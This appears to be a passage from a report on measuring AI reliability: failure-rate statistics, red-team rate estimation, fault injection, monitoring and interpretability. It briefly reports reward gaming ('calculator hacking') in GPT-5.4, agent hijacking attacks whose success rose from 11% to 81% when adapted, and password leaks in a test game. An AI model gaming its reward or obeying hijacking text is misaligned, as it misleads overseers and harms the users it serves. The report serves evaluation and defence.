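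One possible solution is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and choose the output by majority vote. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Directly measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring how often the whole system fails, so voting may make the system safer without making its safety easier to prove.

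Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than anyone uses them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their target requires about 1.1 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. Some AI systems are also used rarely enough to test this way. A model that helps a committee with 50 decisions a year can go through 3,000 tests in a day or two, and passing them all would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 20 years. Systems that control machinery are much harder to test adequately. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at about one failure in 100 million hours and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it.

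Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that the bounds from testing are too weak for avionics, but questions whether the software itself has to be ultra reliable.

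### Adding what the tester already believes

The even-odds rule applies to a tester who starts with no useful knowledge. Most developers know something, perhaps from design reviews or from running a similar system. In Bayesian statistics, the tester expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate.

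Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most b, a looser limit. For a clean test, the worst prior puts all of θ at exactly ε. It puts the rest just above b, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of passing. After n clean runs:

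Confidence that the rate is at most b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean runs. One who starts 50% confident needs about 3,270, and one who starts 10% confident needs about 5,710.

The 90% itself needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method had succeeded on every previous project. With n successes in n projects and no other knowledge, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. This estimate assumes the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a language model that differs from its predecessor in size, data and training. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

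Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that runs are independent. They found that testing can be futile for someone who starts with too little confidence, because even favourable results eventually reduce it. In some cases, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a long run of successes may mean that they came in a cluster and that the tests never reached the conditions in which the system fails. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate a more directly useful figure, the worst-case probability that the software will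 run without failure.

### Learning from failures and fixes

A software reliability growth model uses a program's debugging history. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again and record the time between failures. If the gaps get steadily longer, the model extrapolates the trend to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix.

Testing a program and fixing its faults works for modest targets but has diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time early in testing was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about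 once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. The model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs for the program to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Pan and colleagues suggest using growth models for AI, counting retraining or a tighter rule as a repair. Growth models often assume that repairs are perfect. This seems even less safe for a language model than for ordinary software, because a programmer can often limit a fix to a few lines, but retraining changes parameters that the model uses for many other tasks.

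### Simulating use before release

A developer with an older model already in use can take realistic test inputs from its conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from these conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts the failures. This largely solves the problem of the operational profile, and the new model is less likely to recognise a test, because the messages came from real users.

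The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly, but overall it was no more accurate than guessing that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

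Simulation still samples directly, so the number of runs limits how rare a failure it can detect, as in any other test. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 conversations, which is also the upper bound on the failure rate that 100,000 runs without a failure would give. At that rate, a chatbot with a million conversations a day could fail about 30 times a day.

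### From a failure found by search to a rate

Testers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. Red teams are people or programs that try to make a system fail, usually by starting with promising prompts and changing the ones that come closest to causing a failure. Suppose an automated red team tries 1,000 prompts on the benefits assistant and 50 of them cause leaks. The 5% is the success rate of the red team's prompts. The leak rate in actual use depends on how often claimants send prompts like these, which the search doesn't measure.

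Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to happen in practice, and can also miss real ones by looking at the wrong kind of input. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate. A failure that a search does find is still useful, because it shows that the rate is above zero and gives developers something to fix. If attackers can copy the prompt that caused the failure, the rate in use will depend on how often they send it. Similarly, Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports can't give a failure rate unless someone also records how much people used the system.

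Importance sampling gets a rate from a search by correcting for how much the search favoured failures. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model they tested by adding a fixed pattern to its internal values, a technique called activation steering. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

Estimated rate = (1 / k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

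Here k is the number of replies, h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is its probability under the original model, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe model. Suppose 100 of 500 replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.1 / 500, or 1 in 5,000.

The researchers tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. The estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, so 500 were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. The direct samples also showed that a single answer can be misleading. With greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74%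 of them.

This method needs access to the model's parameters, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it. It can also underestimate the risk, without any warning, if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. Each estimate is for one request, so the office would still need to know how often claimants make that request.

An adaptive search can also estimate the failure rate across many prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with a random batch of prompts and keep those that produce the most extreme replies, for example the top 10%. They make small changes to these prompts, keep only the changes whose replies are still at least that extreme, then repeat the process. After three rounds, the prompts represent the most extreme thousandth of the original population. If half of them produce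 replies extreme enough to count as failures, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000.

The method needs only a model's replies, and the researchers used it on ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 prompts, they could estimate how often a model writes far too much, which wastes computing power. But a formula generated the prompts as strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, so the rates depend on which model supplied the vocabulary. The researchers say the results allow controlled comparisons between models and are not estimates of how often failures happen in use.

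### Forecasting the worst case

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They start from the fact that a prompt can be close to causing a failure without causing one. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

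ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for large scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst score among n prompts in use, they set S to 1 / n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) / a.

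Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, and the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then a 1.5% chance for the worst of 10,000 prompts and a 7.9% chance for the worst of 100,000.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested two Claude models and their base versions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. However, the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

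Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5. All the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts they were meant to represent, and the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

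Two studies from 2026 tested this approach further, with different results. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to better estimate elicitation probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests. They forecast the worst case accurately, but the test was fairly easy because they used a random 30% of the requests to predict the other 70%, so both parts probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

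In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real messages to a chatbot that a filter had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts of the worst case were too low for all eleven models they tested (270 million to 32 billion parameters). In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 messages to predict the worst of 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set was only about eight times the size of the smaller one.

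A forecast can be too low because the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of message. The line then describes only the common kinds, and fitting it more carefully will not correct the error. The forecast is also too low when the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. Both errors make a system look safer than it is.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the models much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of about three. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by getting worse. Without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing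 the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

The largest retrained model had 8 billion parameters, and most organisations can't retrain the model they use anyway. They can still check a forecast before relying on it. The benefits office could fit the line to 250 past conversations, see whether it predicts the worst of the next 2,000, and add any kind of question that the first 250 lacked.

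## Testing behaviour under stress and recovery afterwards

The benefits office can't use a failure rate from ordinary days to predict what its assistant will do when the rates database goes down. Such outages may come twice a year, and claimants would suffer if the office waited for one. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between AI agents, describes the usual alternative, fault injection, in which testers cause a fault at a chosen point and record what follows. Netflix popularised a similar practice, chaos engineering, by deliberately breaking parts of its live service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied chaos engineering to language-model agents.

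### Measuring the loss and the recovery

The tester starts by naming the function to protect. For the benefits office, that might be giving claimants either the right payment figure or a plain statement that no figure is available. If the office counted only right figures, an assistant that declined to answer during an outage would score no better than one that invented amounts.

Next, the tester chooses the disturbances and sets their strength. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with representative conditions and then moving towards the limits, where failures become more likely or more severe. The strength should be expressed in numbers where possible, such as the share of database requests that fail and how long the failures last. Amazon Web Services' guidance for customers who build agents, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, advises writing down in advance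 when the fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. It also advises repeating the experiments at least monthly.

The tester then runs comparable tasks before, during and after the disturbance. Here are the results for an agent that updates claimants' files and loses one of its tools:

| Phase | Success rate | Share of normal performance |
|---|---|---|
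| Before the fault | 0.90 | 100% |
| Tool broken | 0.50 | 56% |
| After a restart | 0.85 | 94% |

The agent retained 56% of its normal performance during the fault (0.50 / 0.90) and recovered to 94% of it afterwards (0.85 / 0.90). "Recovered" could also mean the share of the loss that the agent regained, which is 88% (0.35 / 0.40). Publishing all three success rates (0.90, 0.50 and 0.85) avoids the confusion.

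Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness as accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. This agent scores 0.56. An agent that stayed at 0.50 after the restart until an engineer repaired its files would get the same score, although the office would much prefer the first one. The ratio can also favour a worse agent. An agent whose accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.54 scores 0.90, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.72 scores 0.80, even though the second is more accurate in normal conditions and under stress.

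Neither percentage in the table shows how long the trouble lasted. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, uses a formula that includes duration. Liu designed it for people who work with AI, but the arithmetic suits any system. With a normal success rate of q₀ and a rate of qₖ in each of K equal periods:

Retained function = 1 − (1 / K) × Σ max(0, 1 − qₖ / q₀)

If the tool is broken for one hour out of ten and the agent then runs at 0.85, the retained function is 0.91. If the tool is broken for six hours, the retained function is 0.71, although the lowest point and the final level are the same in both cases.

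These figures have sampling error. With 100 separate tasks in each phase, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 67% for the 56% figure and from about 85% to 104% for the 94% figure, so the tester couldn't say whether the agent had fully recovered.

The ratio of stressed to normal performance is the closest to an accepted measure of performance loss. Engineers have long measured recovery by the average time to detect a failure and the average time to repair it, and Pan and colleagues propose both measures for AI. Agent benchmarks rarely report them. Rabanser and colleagues leave out repair time because they consider it a property of the infrastructure, not the agent's behaviour, so a buyer who relies on their scores still has to measure recovery separately.

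### Reworded and reformatted requests

To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task five times the way people really type, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. In a separate test, they changed the format of the data agents received, for example by renaming fields or turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". Most of the 15 models kept nearly all their accuracy when formats changed. The losses from rewording varied substantially between models, and the newest models were only modestly better.

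A person needs to check rewritten tasks. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and then asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent two steps. If some rewordings make tasks easier and others confuse the agent, the effects partly cancel out and the agent looks more robust than it is.

An average over wordings can also be misleading. If an assistant answers every question correctly in four wordings out of five, its average is 80%, but it gets no question right in all five. The office could report the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, which applies the idea of pass^k (the chance that all k runs succeed) to phrasing. This share will depend on how many wordings the office tries and how odd they are. Rabanser and colleagues define four levels of rewording, from swapped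 synonyms to realistic typing, but the field has no common scale.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate when the temperature drops because it had no training data from freezing weather. Other shifts are gradual, as when dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images changes. The committee warned that models can't robustly detect when an input is unlike their training data, so testers shouldn't count on the system to flag such inputs.

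Developers who control the training data can test how a model handles conditions missing from that data. For example, they can train an image classifier without winter photographs, test it on winter photographs and compare the result with its score on the other seasons. Even a small shift in the data can lower performance, as the scores on the rebuilt ImageNet showed.

Someone who buys a language model usually doesn't know what was in its training data, and so can't tell which inputs lie outside it. Dates are a practical substitute for that knowledge. If payment rules change in April, a benefits office can compare the model's answers about the changed rules with its answers about rules that stayed the same. It can also compare answers for a group of claimants who have only recently started using the service with answers for existing claimants.

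A model's behaviour can also shift within one conversation. Pan and colleagues cite Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), who put models under pressure over many turns and measured how long they took to contradict themselves. Abrupt changes in meaning from one turn to the next sharply raised the risk of contradiction. The same statistical method could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer.

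A tester can set a tool to fail on 20% of requests, but there is no agreed unit for distribution shift, meaning how far a set of questions lies from a model's training data. Two teams can therefore both report a 10% drop in performance under distribution shift even if one team's questions were much further from the training data than the other's.

### Broken tools and services

An agent's tool can fail openly, by returning an error message, or silently, by returning data that looks normal but is wrong. Either kind of fault can be temporary or permanent. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called ToolMaze to test all four combinations on 400 tasks with simulated tools. An agent could succeed by trying again, by switching to another tool, or by stopping properly if no other route existed. The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and then with one that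 warned of possible tool failures. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by two of the nine models.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With alert | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| False data, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
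| False data, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Silent faults did by far the most damage because the agents treated the false data as correct. The alert helped a lot and had little downside when nothing was wrong, so part of the loss came from the instructions rather than a fixed limit of the models. Even with the alert, both models completed fewer than half the tasks with false data.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller test of five agent set-ups. On average, they passed between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 cases when a tool failed to run, and between 4.2 and 5.2 when it returned bad data.

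*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its faults on problems that people had reported, rather than choosing them by hand, as the researchers above did. The team used a language model to classify 57,240 public discussion threads about tool servers, then injected faults in the proportions they found. The 1,350 runs covered every combination of two open models, three agent frameworks, 25 tasks and three conditions, three times each. The average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, about 40% of the agents' normal performance.

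The model with 120 billion parameters retained no greater share than the one with 20 billion, though the uncertainty allows for a modest difference either way, and both models come from one family. The choice of framework seemed to matter more, but Iannillo and colleagues call that evidence suggestive. People tend to report faults that persist, so 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment measured loss well but could hardly measure recovery.

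Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed. Much of the difference is probably because their test was milder. They injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published procedure the testing software retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before it returns an error. All three retries fail for only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees an error on roughly 2% of its calls. A high score shows that an agent can cope with occasional errors, but the office would need a harsher test to learn how it would handle a real outage.

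An agent can also score well under faults by ignoring its tool. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, the agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. That is harmless for converting miles to kilometres, but a benefits assistant that quoted payment rates from memory during an outage could give claimants last year's figures. A marker who checked only whether the answer looked complete would miss the error. Iannillo and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives credit only when the agent used its tools appropriately.

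Faults can occur in the connection to the model. Most agents reach their model by sending web requests to a provider. AgentChaos is software that intercepts the replies and delays, damages or replaces them. Pan and colleagues cite the study behind it, by Tan and colleagues (2026), as evidence that reliability depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. The project's page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault settings and gives results for five agent systems and four models. When the systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark, the score of MapCoder, which works through a fixed series of steps, fell by 49 percentage points. The scores of three other systems fell by between 18 and 24 points.

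According to the page, the systems rank in the same order for all four models, but its figures show only that MapCoder always came last. The order of the other three changes with the model. The most useful finding is that shortened replies caused the largest losses and were correctly diagnosed only 4.3% of the time. The agent notices a server error and tries again, but a reply cut off after 30% of its length still looks like ordinary text, so the agent passes it to the next step.

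### What happens after an interruption

An agent that receives an error message has to decide whether to retry, change its request or stop. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the decision depends partly on where the message appears in the conversation. When they left a temporary error in its usual place, five of six mid-sized open models repeated the request in at most 37% of cases. Restating the error in a new user message, with a sentence of guidance, raised success on ToolMaze tasks with visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which also included silent errors.

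Retrying a request isn't always safe. If an agent sends a payment request and loses the connection before it gets confirmation, retrying may pay the claimant twice, and not retrying may leave the claimant unpaid. The standard safeguard is to make requests idempotent, so repeating one has no further effect. The agent attaches a unique key to each payment, and the payment system ignores any request whose key it has already processed.

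Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model outputs through a system that creates alerts and updates tickets, and injected ten kinds of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and again on Linux. Simple versions of the software repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases involving a crash or a duplicate request, while the full version repeated none.

Xu then removed two safeguards from the full version, one at a time. Neither change caused duplicate payments, but both caused failures that a test counting only duplicates would have missed. Without its log of planned and completed actions, the software recovered in only 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300. Xu then restored the log and turned off the check on what had actually happened in the other system. In all 100 cases where the software crashed just after acting, it couldn't tell whether the action had taken place.

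The version with all the safeguards handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a stored record, so faults in the record store left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. Xu tested one piece of software on single computers, and the exact figures will differ elsewhere. Other testers can still use the method, which compares the agent's own log with an independent record of what changed.

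The same comparison could show why the agent in the worked example returned to only 0.85. If the outage left files half-updated, they would keep causing errors after the tool came back, and a second restart would not repair them.

### Deliberate attack

Unlike server faults, attackers adapt to the fixes engineers make. CAISI showed how much this affects measurement in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. Hijacking means that an outsider gets an agent to do something its user did not ask for. With an existing set of tests, the most effective attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the testers adapted their attacks to that model, the success rate against the same agent was 81%.

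The testers also repeated their attempts, which raised average success across several harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts on each task would almost certainly succeed. The agent therefore probably resisted some tasks nearly always and gave way easily on others, so the results for each task are more informative than the average. The model tested is now old, and these percentages don't describe current models.

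A success rate under attack is therefore meaningful only with a description of the testers' effort, including how many attempts they made and whether they could adapt. The AgentCheck set-ups averaged between 7.8 and 10 out of 10 on security faults, but the cases were fixed, so the scores can't show how the agents would do against someone who kept trying. The field has no standard unit for an attacker's effort. As with the red teams described earlier, success in a test also gives no estimate of how often attacks will succeed in use.

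The National Academies committee concluded that testers can't try every possible attack. It recommended that they also test the monitor, by making the model fail in a simulated attack and checking that the monitor detects the failure. The office can then time how long its staff take to stop the agent, withdraw its passwords and reverse what it did. These times are useful even if the real attack is of a kind that nobody simulated.

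### Fallback systems

A fallback takes over when the main system fails. It might be a simpler model, a printed table of rates or a queue for a caseworker. Accuracy during a fault depends on how good the fallback is and how reliably the system switches to it. Suppose the fallback gets 80% of answers right, the broken assistant gets 50%, and the switch works nine times out of ten. Average accuracy during faults is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 77%. If the switch works only half the time, the average is 65%. A tool that returns false data may never trigger the switch, because no part of the system has reported an error.

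A fallback can fail for the same reason as the main system. A second model doesn't help if it reads from the same broken database, so the tester should break each shared part in turn and see what still works. The tester should then restore the main system and check that it takes over again without losing the cases the fallback handled.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, list fallback, rollback to an earlier safe state and gradual reduction of service among the open research problems for AI agents. They are also concerned that running spare models and constant checks uses more computing power and energy, so they suggest increasing protection when a task is risky and reducing it when little is at stake. That would need a reliable measure of risk while the agent is working, and no accepted one exists. Engineers can time a switch between servers with standard methods, but to measure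 the success rate of a fallback that answers questions, they need the same kind of careful test as for the main system.

### People who have to cope when the AI errs

In many organisations, a person is the last fallback when an AI system fails. Liu's framework, published in November 2026, measures how well people keep doing their job when the AI's advice gets worse. It uses the formula above to compare their performance before and after a known drop in quality. Liu applied it to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total.

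In the clearest of these studies, people chose chess moves with the help of an AI whose quality fell from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. Participants chose good moves 69.6% of the time before the drop, 20.8% in the next five rounds and 32.8% in the last five. Over those ten rounds, they averaged 38.5% of their earlier performance. The moves they picked before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from following the AI. Of the 48 participants whose starting scores were high enough to compare, only 8.3% returned to at least 90% of their starting score.

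Two other studies mixed a few wrong recommendations in with good ones. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in a study of people judging art fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. In the other study, on skin conditions, participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 44%. The tasks and people were too different to conclude that expertise explains the smaller loss.

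The people in the art study who held up best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so distrusting the AI isn't a complete solution. Liu recommends reporting performance with both right and wrong advice. If only performance with wrong advice were reported, a warning label that stopped people from using the AI altogether would look like an improvement.

A tester could easily misread the results of the remaining two studies. In a trip-planning task, people seemed to cope worse with bad advice on complex problems, but most of the difference existed before they saw any advice. In a logic task, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the AI was wrong. Training staff to be more realistic about their abilities may not help them catch errors.

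Liu developed the proposed measure while examining these datasets, so it still needs testing on new ones. It is not yet an accepted standard. The chess study had only ten rounds after the change, too few to show whether people would have recovered fully. The benefits office could run a longer version with caseworkers and invented claims, recording each caseworker's own answer before showing the assistant's.

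### Watching for change after release

No stress test covers everything that will happen in use, so someone has to keep measuring performance. Suppose the assistant normally gets 90% of answers right and the office marks 50 random conversations every day. The office has to choose how many wrong answers in one day should trigger an investigation.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a fall to 80% | Average time to notice a fall to 85% |
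|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more wrong | about 310 days | 3.5 days | 16 days |
| 10 or more wrong | about 41 days | 1.8 days | 4.8 days |

The right choice depends on how much an investigation costs and how much harm a few extra days would do. Adding up results over several days would help the office notice a small, lasting fall sooner. Marking takes time, so Pan and colleagues also suggest watching signals that are quicker to check, such as changes in the kinds of question people ask, tool errors and how often staff override the system. A change in these signals doesn't prove that the answers are worse, but the office can use it to decide which conversations to mark first.

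When an agent makes a mistake, noticing it the next day may be too late. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every proposed action through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't switch off. The checkpoint can block clearly forbidden actions and refer doubtful ones to a person. They propose judging it by the severe actions it misses, its false alarms, the time it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they take effect.

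Once an alarm goes off, someone has to find the cause. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark for this task. It consists of recordings of five agent systems with injected faults, with every label that would reveal the fault removed. A diagnostic method must identify the type of fault and where it occurred. Pan and colleagues report that diagnosis remains difficult, even where monitoring is good enough for the damage to be undone quickly.

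Failure counts also need a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Companies had to report the miles driven and each disengagement, when a car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
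| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo drove much further than the others, so it had the most disengagements despite having the lowest rate per mile. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo's small improvement could be chance, since its monthly counts varied more than a simple model would predict. Zoox drove too few miles for a firm conclusion. A disengagement isn't a crash, and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

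Similar calculations would work for AI agents, with hours of work or tool calls instead of miles. But no public dataset links agents' failures to how much the agents were used, which version was running and what engineers changed afterwards. Companies usually keep such data private. Until some of them share it, outsiders can't estimate how often agents fail in use or how quickly they recover, though they can compare how agents behave under injected faults.

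## Adding evidence from inside the model and deciding whether to deploy

A benefits office may still not know whether to launch its assistant after testing it on real questions, estimating how often it fails in rare ways and deliberately cutting off its access to its database. These tests show only how the assistant handled the inputs testers tried. Claimants will send different ones, and the office needs a reason to expect the assistant to behave similarly on them.

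For an aircraft's control software, much of that reason comes from understanding the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that to justify confidence in the very low failure rates such software needs, engineers combine testing with a near-complete account of how the system works, what hazards it creates and how the design deals with them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an account infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. Researchers are working on two partial substitutes: interpretability, which examines the model's internal computation, and formal verification, which proves statements about the model.

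### Tracing one answer through a model

A model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised that the two names often appear together. A tester can't tell which from the answer. The difference matters because a model that works out the state first should also answer correctly for towns it has seldom read about.

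Circuit tracing, developed by Anthropic, is one current way to find out. The analyst runs the model on the prompt and records its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces. These are hard to interpret directly because one unit often responds to many unrelated things, so the analyst builds a replacement model. In it, a trained component called a transcoder rewrites each layer's activity as a combination of features. There are far more features than units, but only a few are active at a time. The aim, according to *WASD* (2026), is for each feature to represent a single thing, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

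Next, the analyst draws an attribution graph, with the words of the prompt at one end, the possible next words at the other and the active features in between. Each link has a weight, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines as:

Weight of the link from s to t = activation of s × influence of s on t

If a Texas feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the feature contributes 2 to that score. A strong path from "Dallas" through the Texas feature to "Austin" supports the two-step explanation.

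The graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) points out that the replacement model makes the computation linear and freezes attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier words. The graph therefore can't explain why the model drew on "Dallas" rather than another word.

To check the hypothesis, the analyst goes back to the original model and removes the Texas features from its activations while it processes the prompt. "Austin" should become much less likely if the answer depends on those features, but little should change if the model memorised the pair. Replacing them with California features should produce "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports this result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A careful analyst also changes unrelated features by the same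 amount, to check whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer.

Interventions like these take a lot of computation. *ADAG* (2026) describes how researchers approximate them with gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each internal value. Removing a feature is a large change, so the approximation may be wrong, and a direct intervention is still better evidence.

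It also helps to decide beforehand what would refute the explanation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* summarises a study in which Hanna and Ameisen asked whether models plan a rhyming word before they reach the end of the line. To count as planning, a feature for the word had to be active before the model wrote it, and changing that feature had to affect the word. The second requirement matters because a feature could be active early and still play no part in the choice.

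### What tracing has found and missed

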